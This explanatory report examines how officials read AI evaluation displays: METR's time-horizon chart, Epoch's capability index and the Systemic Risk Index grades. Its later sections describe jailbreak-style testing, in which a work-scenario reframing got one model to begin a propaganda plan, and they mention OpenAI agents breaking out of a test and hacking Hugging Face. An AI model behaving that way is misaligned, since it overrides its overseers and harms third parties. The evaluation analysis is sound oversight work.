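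Poor comprehension does not always change people's opinions. In Canada, Sevi and colleagues (2020) also showed people COVID-19 figures on linear and logarithmic axes and found that the choice of axis did not affect support for confinement. People may already have made up their minds about lockdowns. Most officials have weaker prior views about AI time horizons, so these results are a poor guide to how much the axis would influence them.

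On a linear axis that reached 16 hours, the dots for GPT-4 and all earlier models would lie almost on the baseline, and readers would not be able to see the steady growth between them. The logarithmic axis is better for showing a rate of growth, provided readers know that is what it shows.

Readers who understand the axis can still misjudge difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally tall on the chart. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls within the 2-to-30-minute range,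 so it may represent less progress than it appears to.

### Experiments on displays of uncertainty

Charts usually show a confidence interval as an error bar, a line through the dot from the bottom of the interval to the top. Even researchers often misread these bars. In *Researchers Misunderstand Confidence Intervals and Standard Error Bars* (2005), Belia and colleagues asked researchers published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine journals to move two averages on a screen until the difference between them was just statistically significant. The 473 who responded made many serious errors, and often confused confidence intervals with standard error bars, which look the same on a chart but are much shorter.

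Two alternatives replace the line with separate possible outcomes that people can count. A quantile dotplot uses dots that each represent an equal share of the probability. If 3 of the 20 dots for a model's time horizon are below four hours, the chance of a horizon below four hours is about 15 per cent. A hypothetical outcome plot is an animation in which each frame shows one possible set of results, so viewers can see how often one model outperforms another.

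Fernandes and colleagues tested dotplots in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making* (2018). Participants decided when to leave for a bus and earned more for better decisions. With dotplots of 50 outcomes, their expected earnings were 97 per cent of the best possible, 5 percentage points more than those of people who were shown no uncertainty. Their decisions also varied less. This is one of the few experiments on such displays to have measured the quality of decisions, but catching a bus, unlike approving an AI system, is something people do often and get quick feedback on.

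The evidence for hypothetical outcome plots is mainly about comprehension. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015) found that people judged the relation between two or three uncertain quantities much more accurately from these animated plots than from static displays. For most questions about a single quantity, the displays did about equally well. Animation would therefore probably help staff more in judging whether Opus 4.6 is really ahead of its predecessor than in estimating Opus 4.6's own horizon.

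Kale and colleagues studied a task closer to the way people use METR's chart. In *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (2018), participants saw a series of data points and decided which of two underlying trends had produced it. With animated plots, they could identify the right trend from weaker evidence than with error bars. Readers of METR's chart make a similar judgement when they ask whether a few high dots in 2026 mean that progress has sped up or only that the measurements are noisy. However, none of these studies used METR's data, and a screenshot can't preserve the animation.

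### The critics' case and METR's reply

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. His main complaint is that the tasks are unrealistic. METR partly concedes this, acknowledging in the original paper that all its tasks can be scored automatically and involve no other agents, and that few of them punish mistakes or require care with limited resources. METR also rated tasks for "messiness", meaning how much they resemble hard work in the real world. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messier half, and he thinks this should have been the main result. Those models are now old, so the 30 per cent is no guide to current systems, but the gap between tidy and messy work is still a reason for caution.

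OpenAI's data on its own staff's work support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. Five months earlier, METR had estimated a model's 50 per cent horizon on METR's own tasks at 16 hours or more. Success at OpenAI varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing certain kinds of code.

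Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart at 80 per cent success are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios compare real work with extrapolations from another index, not with METR's own measurements, so they are mainly evidence against extending the chart's trend line. They still suggest that agencies should test a system on their own work before relying on a horizon from METR.

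Small samples are another weakness. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. Just six tasks fell between two and four hours, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore raise its model's dot by training the model on such contests, without making it much better at other work. Witkin calls the people who provided the human times a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR describes them as professionals with about five years' experience on average, most of them from leading universities, and accepts in its note that top engineers would be faster.

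The 50 per cent success threshold has also drawn criticism. *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a post on Gary Marcus's newsletter, argues that success half the time is useful to a developer who checks every result and discards the failures, but disastrous for a company whose AI system sends its output straight to customers. METR chose 50 per cent partly because higher success rates are harder to measure, and says the trend at 80 per cent is very similar. That similarity supports METR's claim about the pace of progress, but does not help a buyer who needs a system that works nearly every time.

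METR's general reply is that the slope of the line matters more than any single dot. In its note, METR says the paper was meant to estimate how fast horizons were growing and use that to predict when AI might handle tasks that take a person a month. An error that affects all the human times equally would move every dot by the same distance and leave the slope unchanged. The tasks also range in length by a factor of roughly 10,000, so moderate errors in individual times make little difference. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports METR's argument, since the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the calculation.

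The slope is still open to dispute. Errors that grow with task length would bend the line, and according to METR's note, a colleague, Tom Cunningham, warned that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times. If METR has systematically misjudged their length, it may also have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not rule out a related bias, because METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. Fithian's result raises a deeper problem. If equal multiples of human time are not equal steps in difficulty, a straight line on the chart does not necessarily mean steady progress in ability.

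In the explainer *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope rather than the latest point. That is good advice for a ministry planning several years ahead or deciding how many evaluators to hire. An official who has to decide whether to approve one system this month cannot use it, because a trend across dozens of models doesn't show how often that system fails at its intended job.

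METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, models had to design evaluations in one of the new tasks, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. So the models' progress on work that a computer can mark did not carry over to this task, which depends on judgement.

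### The interactive controls and the FAQ

METR's current chart is interactive. Readers can see the 50 or 80 per cent horizons and compare results from the original tasks with those from a larger set. A second chart lets them drill down to one model's logistic curve and the tasks behind it, which are coloured by how often the model succeeded. Readers can step through the models with the arrow keys and watch the curve move to the right. Those who believe that a model can do every task shorter than its horizon can see the short tasks it failed.

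The most important caveat, the uncertainty in the estimates, is harder to find. Lee discovered the confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 by holding his cursor over its dot, and the curve in the second chart has no confidence intervals. People mostly share the chart as a screenshot, so much of the audience never sees the controls. Marcus made a similar complaint in 2025 in *The latest AI scaling graph*, objecting that social media posts generalised beyond the particular kinds of task to which the paper limited its claims.

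Below the charts, METR corrects common misreadings in a list of frequently asked questions. It explains that the horizon is not how long an AI can act autonomously, that a two-hour horizon does not mean an AI can do every two-hour intellectual task, and that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The answers are clear, but a reader has to suspect a misunderstanding and scroll down to find them.

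METR's page describes no test of whether its controls or FAQ answers improve anyone's understanding. A researcher could run a basic test cheaply by giving some officials only the screenshot and others the full page. The researcher would ask both groups whether a model with a two-hour horizon can work unattended for two hours, and whether it would be safe to give it one-hour tasks without checking the results. A third group could see the screenshot with the hours relabelled as human working time and the intervals drawn on the chart, which would show whether these changes help people who never read the FAQ.

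## The Epoch Capabilities Index and the reduction of many benchmarks to one score

METR's chart depends on one set of tasks, which are almost too easy to measure the newest models. Epoch AI avoids this problem with a composite score, one number computed from several benchmarks or measures. Its *Overview* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on 41 benchmarks and puts models on a single scale of "general capability". An official can then rank dozens of models by this score without knowing what any of the benchmarks tests.

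*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, funded the paper, and some DeepMind staff co-wrote it. Epoch describes the index itself as its own independent product.

### How the index places models and benchmarks on one scale

A simple average of benchmark scores would not work, because few models are tested on the same benchmarks. A model tested only on hard benchmarks would look worse than a weaker model tested on easy ones. A single benchmark would not work for long either. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that leading models score so close to 100 per cent that the test no longer separates them.

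Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, solves it by estimating the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Ho and colleagues do the same for AI models and whole benchmarks:

score(*m*, *b*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*α* × (*C* − *D*)))

Here *m* is a model, *b* is a benchmark and e is the constant, about 2.718. *C* is the model's capability, which Epoch publishes as its index value, and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. Each benchmark has its own slope, *α*, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases relative to difficulty. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 per cent. METR fits a curve of the same shape, but it measures difficulty by how long the work takes people, whereas Epoch infers it from the AI models' scores.

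Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. WeirdML, in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems, has a slope of 0.08. For a model with an index value of 150, *C* − *D* is 4.6. On ARC-AGI, 0.21 × 4.6 is 0.966, and 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.966) gives an expected score of about 72 per cent. On WeirdML, the same gap gives about 59 per cent.

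For models scoring 169 and 174 on the index, the formula predicts ARC-AGI scores of 99.3 and 99.8 per cent, which are too close to separate the models. The WeirdML predictions, 87 and 91 per cent, still differ a little.

Nobody knows the capabilities, difficulties or slopes in advance, so a computer adjusts them all together until the predicted scores match the real ones as closely as possible. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing.

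Although the table has gaps, models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to compare models that have no benchmark in common. Suppose an old model scores 80 per cent on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50 per cent on a hard one, and neither has a score on the other benchmark. A third model scores 95 per cent on the easy benchmark and 20 per cent on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the third model is 29 points above the easy benchmark and 14 below the hard one, so the benchmarks are 43 points apart. The old model is 14 points above the easy benchmark and the new model is level with the hard one, so the new model is 29 points ahead of the old one.

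If the third model had scored 97 per cent on the easy benchmark instead of 95, the new model's lead would have been 35 points. So small errors on nearly saturated tests can matter a lot when there are few links. In practice there are usually several links, and Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10 and 90 per cent.

The fit does not determine the scale, because adding ten points to every capability and difficulty would not change any prediction. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that values mean nothing by themselves and are only useful for comparing models.

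### The leading models and the uncertainty in their values

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, has the highest score so far on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it scored 174, compared with 169 for the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Jaeho Lee had earlier put Astra at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Epoch fits all the models together, so new data about some of them can shift the values of others. It also changed its statistical method in the autumn, which moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. An agency that reports an index value should therefore also record the date.

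With the new method, Epoch can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another. Bogaart and colleagues put it at 72 per cent for Astra over Claude Opus 5.5 and 99 per cent for Astra over Claude Fable 5.1. These figures are easier to use than two overlapping error bars, but they apply only to the general scale. In Jaeho Lee's figures, Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering and Astra scored 164, so the 99 per cent figure could mislead an official choosing a coding assistant.

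The index also comes with 90 per cent intervals. In a table from Epoch AI covering models up to summer 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol has a value of 161 and an interval from 159 to 164, while Claude Opus 5 has 162 and an interval from 159 to 165. These intervals overlap too much to rank the two models on this evidence. Some intervals are much wider, such as 141 to 158 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because Epoch fixed their values to define the scale. This could make them look like the best-measured models on a chart, but any uncertainty about them shows up in the other models' intervals.

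Differences between values are harder to interpret than the ranking. According to the same table, the leading value has risen by about 14 points a year since the first "reasoning" models in September 2024, so Fable 5.2's five-point lead equals about four months of progress. When Epoch launched the index, five points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, but nobody can easily check whether that still holds for the newest models because METR's tasks are too short for them.

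Epoch says that in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. A forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that such scales may rank models correctly but get the distances between them wrong. Fithian criticized METR's chart on similar grounds. It is therefore safer to conclude that Fable 5.2 is ahead of Astra than that progress has doubled in speed.

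### Principal component analysis

The index is based on the assumption that one number can describe a model's capability. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a way to test how far that is true. It is a form of dimension reduction, which means reducing data with many variables to a few, usually one or two, so that they can be plotted.

PCA starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Here is an invented one, with scores in per cent. The last column shows what PCA produces from the other three:

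| Model | Maths | Coding | Refusal of dangerous requests | Position on the first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 29 | 31 | 90 | −42 |
| E | 53 | 47 | 70 | −14 |
| F | 67 | 73 | 70 | 14 |
| G | 91 | 89 | 90 | 42 |

The analyst first centres the table by subtracting each column's average from the scores in that column. The averages are 60, 60 and 80, so model G's scores become 31, 29 and 10. Each model is a point in a space with one axis per test. Because maths and coding scores rise together, the four points form a long, thin cloud. PCA finds the first principal component, which is the line through the middle of the cloud along which the points are most spread out.

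Next, the analyst projects each point onto the line by moving it to the nearest spot there. A model's position on the line is a weighted sum of its centred scores. In this table the weights, often called loadings, are 0.707 for maths, 0.707 for coding and 0 for refusal. Model G's position is 0.707 × 31 + 0.707 × 29 + 0 × 10, or about 42.

An overseer should ask to see the loadings. The equal positive loadings on maths and coding mean that the component is roughly an average of the two, and the zero loading on refusal means that refusal makes no difference to a model's position.

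Analysts usually report instead how much of the variance a component explains. Variance is a measure of spread based on squared distances from the average. In this table, the first component explains 90 per cent of the variance. The missing 9 or 10 per cent includes all the information about refusal, so an agency that requires a refusal score of at least 80 could not tell from the positions of E and F that it would have to reject them.

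The 90 per cent also depends partly on how the analyst prepared the table. Many analysts first rescale the columns so that each has the same spread. Doing that here reduces the first component's share to 66 per cent for the same models. Adding more maths tests would raise it again. A high share therefore means that scores on the chosen tests largely rise and fall together, and an analyst who chooses mostly similar tests will get a high share.

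### How much one dimension explains in real benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied PCA to the data behind the index. The first component explained about half the variance. Its loadings were all positive, and those listed for the main benchmarks ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others. Tests of human intelligence give a similar result, and their first component typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance.

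The second component was much smaller and only borderline significant when Epoch compared it with components from random data. It had positive loadings for tests in which agents use computers and carry out office tasks, and negative loadings for video, visual physics and the hardest mathematics. A colleague of the analyst recognised the pattern as Anthropic's Claude, which is why it is called "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's. Plotting models on both components would therefore show a difference in style between companies that is not visible in the index.

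Many of the table's cells were empty, so Epoch filled them with estimates from the five most similar cases, which could make models look more alike than they are. The components after the first two were about the size that random noise would produce, but differences outside the first two could still matter for safety. PCA finds patterns that many models share, so a dangerous weakness in one model on one test may never form a component of its own.

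Studies differ on how many dimensions there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two studies from 2023, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three dimensions (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found only one general factor.

Epoch AI found median correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 between pairs of benchmarks, whether or not they belonged to the same category. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no such relation.) Epoch AI notes that including models released years apart raises these correlations, because such models differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary are closely related among children aged 4 to 16, but taller adults do not necessarily know more words. For an official choosing between two models from this autumn, the general score is therefore likely to predict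 individual skills less well than the published correlations suggest.

Epoch's analysis of Claudiness offers two explanations for the dominant first component. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that a model which improves in one area improves in all of them. Or they may have many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. The difference matters to a public body because, under the second explanation, a high index value does little to predict performance on a task that no developer has trained for, such as applying one country's housing law. Epoch treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the second explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

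### Equal averages with unequal weaknesses

A model that scores 90, 90 and 30 on three benchmarks has the same average as a model that scores 70 on all three. The average hides the first model's weakness, as it did for the invented model A.

Epoch's more sophisticated method does not necessarily avoid this. If the three benchmarks have the same difficulty and slope, the formula must predict the same score on all of them for a given model. The version in Ho's paper minimises the squared errors, so its best prediction for both models is 70, and both get the same capability value. But the errors, or residuals, are all zero for the even model and 20, 20 and −40 for the uneven one. A display could mark the −40 beside the overall value, which would give the overseer a reason to look at the individual benchmark scores.

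Ho and colleagues use residuals to find specialised models. On SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark in OpenAI's launch chart, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability value predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch also publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the mathematics and software engineering values keep the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes but re-estimate each model's capability from its results in that field alone. A model with a maths value of 160 and a general value of 155 performs on maths tests as a typical model at 160 would. These values do not show which field is advancing fastest, because Epoch scales them all to rise at the same overall pace.

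The cybersecurity value needed 34 extra benchmarks because the general index includes almost none in that field. The general ranking therefore reflects hacking ability only as far as that ability correlates with mathematics, coding and the other skills it tests. This limits its use to an official who, after the attack on Hugging Face, might well consult it to see which models could do something similar.

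### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

Adding a separate safety score may provide less new information than its name suggests. If the invented table included a truthfulness test with scores of 36, 52, 69 and 84 for models D to G, those scores would rise almost exactly in step with the first component. A chart with one bar for capability and one for truthfulness would appear to show two findings, although readers could have predicted the truthfulness score from the capability score. The refusal scores do add information because they have no correlation with the first component.

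Ren and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made this comparison for real benchmarks and dozens of models. They used PCA to derive a general capability score from ordinary benchmarks and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with it. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability improvements as safety progress, which is easy to do with such benchmarks, even unintentionally.

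When a test's scores correlate highly with capability, a rising score is poor evidence that a developer's safety work succeeded. The test still has value, because a more capable model may really give fewer false answers, and the people who rely on those answers benefit whatever the cause. Comparing models of similar capability would be fairer. If F scored 69 for truthfulness and most models at its level scored 80, the shortfall would deserve attention, even though F is better than everything released two years earlier.

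### Displays that keep the profile

A radar chart shows all of a model's scores instead of combining them. It has one axis for each test, arranged like the spokes of a wheel. A line joins the scores on neighbouring axes to make a polygon, and a low score makes a visible dent. Readers may compare models by the polygon's area, which is a bad guide to overall performance.

On a radar chart with four axes at right angles, the area of a model's shape is half the product of two sums, each adding the scores on opposite axes. If a model scores 90 on two tests and 30 on the other two, its area depends on the order of the axes. With the two 90s next to each other, the area is (90 + 30) × (90 + 30) ÷ 2, or 7,200. With the 90s opposite each other, it is (90 + 90) × (30 + 30) ÷ 2, or 5,400. The same model therefore looks a third bigger in the first arrangement. A model that scored 60 on all four tests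 would also have an area of 7,200, so a designer could make the two models look equal in size or clearly different just by reordering the axes.

Area also exaggerates improvement. If a model's scores all double from 30 to 60, its area quadruples, even though every point is plotted correctly. The scores have risen by 100 per cent and the area by 300 per cent, a lie factor of 3.

A parallel coordinates plot draws the axes as vertical lines side by side and each model as a zigzag across them. It has no area to misread, and if a model is strong in coding and weak in refusal, its zigzag drops steeply between those two axes. The drop is only easy to see if the axes are next to each other, so their order matters here as well. With forty models, the zigzags are also hard to follow unless the reader can highlight one at a time.

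Small multiples are sets of small charts with the same layout and scale, such as one bar chart per model. They take up more room than a single chart, and comparing many models on one test means looking back and forth between panels. Using one panel per test, with one bar per model, makes that comparison easy but spreads each model's results across panels. An approving official who wants to find a model's worst result needs one panel per model, while a buyer comparing suppliers on a particular test needs one panel per test.

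Experiments give some support for the straight layouts. Goldberg and Helfman (2011), in *Eye Tracking for Visualization Evaluation*, had 32 people look up values in linear and radial versions of several kinds of graph. Participants were faster with the linear versions, and their eye movements suggested that following a circular path from a point to its value took extra time. They made few errors with either version, so the experiment is stronger evidence about speed than about comprehension. Cleveland and McGill's bar-chart experiments also support the straight layouts, since a radar chart has no shared baseline. Finding one weak result among many and making the right decision about it is a different task from reading a value, and an overseer's performance on it could differ.

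A profile chart with all 41 benchmarks on it would be unreadable, so a designer has to group or select them, which brings back some of the choices that a composite score involves. A reasonable compromise would be to show the general value with its interval, a few values for particular fields, and the results that fall furthest below what the model's capability predicts. Epoch AI's public page already has a useful feature of this kind. For each benchmark, it shows a curve that converts an index value into an expected score, with dots for the real scores of individual models. A reader can see both what an index value of 150 means on a familiar test and how far models stray from the prediction.

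### Comparability against hidden judgements

The best argument for a single score is that it allows comparisons that a table of separate benchmarks does not. GPT-4 and Fable 5.2 differ so much that most tests are too easy for one or too hard for the other, but the index connects them through the models in between. It also makes changes in the pace of progress easier to notice. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method could detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months under moderate noise. It also raised false alarms in 38 per cent of simulations in which nothing had changed, so they recommend it for flagging cases that need investigation, a use that suits an office deciding where to send a small staff.

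Epoch does not set its index's weights by hand, because the fit determines how much each benchmark counts. Epoch can give this answer to critics who object that the weights in composite scores contain value judgements readers cannot see. In the formula, a benchmark has the most influence on a model's index value when the benchmark's slope is steep and the model scores near 50 per cent on it. For a model at 150 on the index, one extra index point adds about 4 percentage points to the expected ARC-AGI score and 2 to the expected WeirdML score. For a model at 174, it adds only about 0.05 and 0.7, so ARC-AGI hardly affects that model's index value.

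This is a sensible way to separate models, but it doesn't account for how much harm a failure would cause. A test that every leading model passes counts for almost nothing, even if passing it is essential for a hospital. The score also depends on which benchmarks people choose before the fit. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, and a regulator concerned with discrimination would probably choose different ones. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection is likely to lean towards mathematics and reasoning. They also point out that splitting one benchmark into two would roughly double its weight, even though the questions would be the same.

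*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) notes that researchers mostly designed benchmarks to compare methods for practical applications, even when the hope of measuring general intelligence inspired the field. The strong first component shows that scores on these tests are correlated, but that doesn't make the tests a representative sample of everything a model might do at work.

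Epoch partly addresses the problem of hidden choices by publishing its method and code, so others can repeat the calculation with different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* also describes a planned feature that would let users choose their own subset of benchmarks, so an agency could see whether a ranking holds under different priorities. Companies' private versions are harder to check. A page of notes titled *Epoch AI* says that Anthropic has adapted the index for internal use with hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and that the resulting values are not directly comparable with the public ones, despite the shared name.

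Different single scores can also disagree. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before it receives further training, and use it to inform shared safety standards. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the disclosure but notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Epoch's index puts them 27 points apart, at 126 and 153. Perplexity leaves out later training and the shift to reasoning models, which apparently accounted for most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

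A legal threshold based on the Epoch index would have a different weakness, as it could miss a model built for hacking. Epoch warns that highly specialised models may get low scores despite being very capable in their own field. Developers can also train for well-known benchmarks, and Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, do so more aggressively. A public body choosing such a model to run on its own computers may therefore find it further behind the leading models than the index scores indicate, and would learn more from testing the model on its own cases.

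## The Systemic Risk Index, an interactive dashboard of letter grades

The Systemic Risk Index, a September 2026 dashboard from the research group EuroSafeAI, grades AI companies and their models from F− to A+ on four risks. Users can adjust some of the weighting with on-screen controls, whereas Epoch leaves most of the weighting in its index to a statistical fit. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) say they built the dashboard for people outside AI research, such as journalists and policy analysts.

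The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess systemic risks, but it does not specify which tests they should use. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, offers one way to comply. Developers who follow it must always assess four risks, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. The dashboard has a row for each:

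| Risk | Meaning in the Code, in brief | Benchmarks that count towards the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Making such weapons much easier to obtain or use, or more damaging | 2 |
| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | 3 |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | 1 |
| Harmful manipulation | Distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do | 11 |

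Emmerson and colleagues tested 18 models from nine companies on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. The expanded dashboard has 20 benchmark rows, three of which are diagnostics that do not affect the grades. The models do not include GPT-6 Astra or any Claude Fable model, which lead Epoch's index, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's grades do not cover their most capable systems.

### From one test item to a grade

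One item, from the SocialHarmBench benchmark, is a request for an AI system that spreads propaganda against feminist movements. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused, but the refusal does not count towards the grade because the item is public and a model may have memorised the right response during training.

The model then receives five altered versions of the item. Four are short: a paraphrase, a switch between formal and casual language, a new framing such as a request for a list of steps, and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure of its answer. Another AI model writes the fifth, placing the request in an invented work situation. In the published example, a strategist at a consulting firm supplies a meeting transcript and an internal report, then makes the same request. This time Llama 4 Maverick agreed and began to outline a plan.

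Each response is scored by the benchmark's own rule, which here treats producing the content as a failure. In the view that counts only the worst response to each item, Meta's models score 56.3 out of 100 on SocialHarmBench, a C+. Averaging that with their scores on the other ten manipulation benchmarks gives 31.3, a D. Their average across the four risks is 33.9, and Meta's overall grade is a D+.

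Several of those ten benchmarks have little to do with the Code's definition of manipulation. One lowers a model's score if it favours figures from autocratic regimes when naming a country's role models. Another tests whether the model corrects a famous quotation's false attribution. Meta's D grade is therefore poor evidence that its models would manipulate voters.

The four risks count equally towards the overall score, however many benchmarks each has. The only loss-of-control benchmark therefore accounts for a quarter of that score, while each manipulation benchmark accounts for about 2 per cent. The loss-of-control benchmark consists of forced-choice questions, for example about whether the model wants power or would side with other AI systems against people. The answers are weak evidence of how a model behaves during a long task, such as the test in which OpenAI's agents broke out and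 hacked Hugging Face.

Averaging can also hide an alarming result. Google scored 60.9, a B−, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. It scored 97.2 (A+) on HarmBench, which contains direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm, but only 24.6 (D−) on SOSBench, whose requests are specific enough for the answers to be useful in practice. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026), a catalogue of 195 AI safety benchmarks, warns that the benchmarks are too varied to compare naively, which is also a reason to be careful about averaging them.

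### Average and worst-case scores

Readers can switch between two ways of combining scores from the altered versions. In the average view, the work scenario counts as much as the four short versions together. In the worst-case view, the dashboard averages each item's lowest score.

This invented example has two models, four dangerous requests and, to keep the table small, only two versions of each request. A refusal scores 100 and a harmful answer scores 0.

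| Request | Model H, paraphrase | Model H, scenario | Model H, lowest | Model J, paraphrase | Model J, scenario | Model J, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average | 75 | 75 | 50 | 75 | 75 | 75 |

Models H and J each give two harmful answers and have an average score of 75. But someone who tries both versions of each request can get harmful help from H on two of the four requests, and from J on only one. The worst-case scores, 50 for H and 75 for J, show this difference.

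The same pattern appears in two real models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Both average about 72.4, but Gemma's worst-case score is 50.3 and Llama's is 35.8. Emmerson and colleagues report that each of the 18 models scores 14 to 37 points lower in the worst case than on average. Claude Sonnet 5 has the smallest drop, from about 88 to 73, and Llama 3.1 8B has the largest.

Switching between the average and worst-case views moves no model more than two places in the ranking, so an official choosing which models to examine first would get much the same list either way. The switch matters much more if an agency sets a minimum score. With a minimum of 70, 13 of the 18 models would pass in the average view and only two in the worst-case view.

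Part of the fall is arithmetic. Suppose a model has a 95 per cent chance of refusing each version of a request, independently of the other versions. Its average score is 95, but it refuses all five versions of a request only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). With ten versions, this would drop to 60 per cent. A worst-case score therefore depends on how many versions the testers wrote, so worst-case scores from dashboards with different numbers of versions are not comparable.

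"Worst case" is also a rather strong name for this measure. Under the Code, developers' own evaluations should match the techniques of realistic attackers, who can try far more than five fixed versions. The dashboard takes the lowest score only among versions of the same item, then averages across items, benchmarks and risks, so even in this view Google's D− is averaged into a B−.

The average view hides that some models score higher in the work scenarios than on the short versions, while others score lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 86.7 on the short versions to 93.2 in the work scenarios, whereas Gemma 4 31B fell from 78.5 to 66.2. A public body that plans to give a model documents and a job description would learn more from the scenario scores alone than from the average.

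### Checks on the graders and the altered items

Two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.5, independently grade the responses to benchmarks that don't have fixed answers. To check the models' grading, Emmerson and colleagues had two people grade a sample without seeing the models' scores. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.82 between the two people, and 0.78 and 0.79 between the people and the two models.

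The AI graders agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other, though the sample was small. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Luna covers 95 responses, only five of them about loss of control, and the comparison with Claude covers 83, because Claude refused to score 12. Agreement was lower for manipulation, at 0.66 between GPT-5.6 Luna and the human graders. The AI graders were made by OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies with the highest overall grades. Nothing in the results suggests that they favoured their own companies' models, but the sample is too small to rule out a slight bias.

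In another check, one person compared 96 altered items with the originals and judged that 80 of them (83 per cent) still tested the same harm. For manipulation, only four of the eight paraphrases and four of the eight changes between formal and casual language passed.

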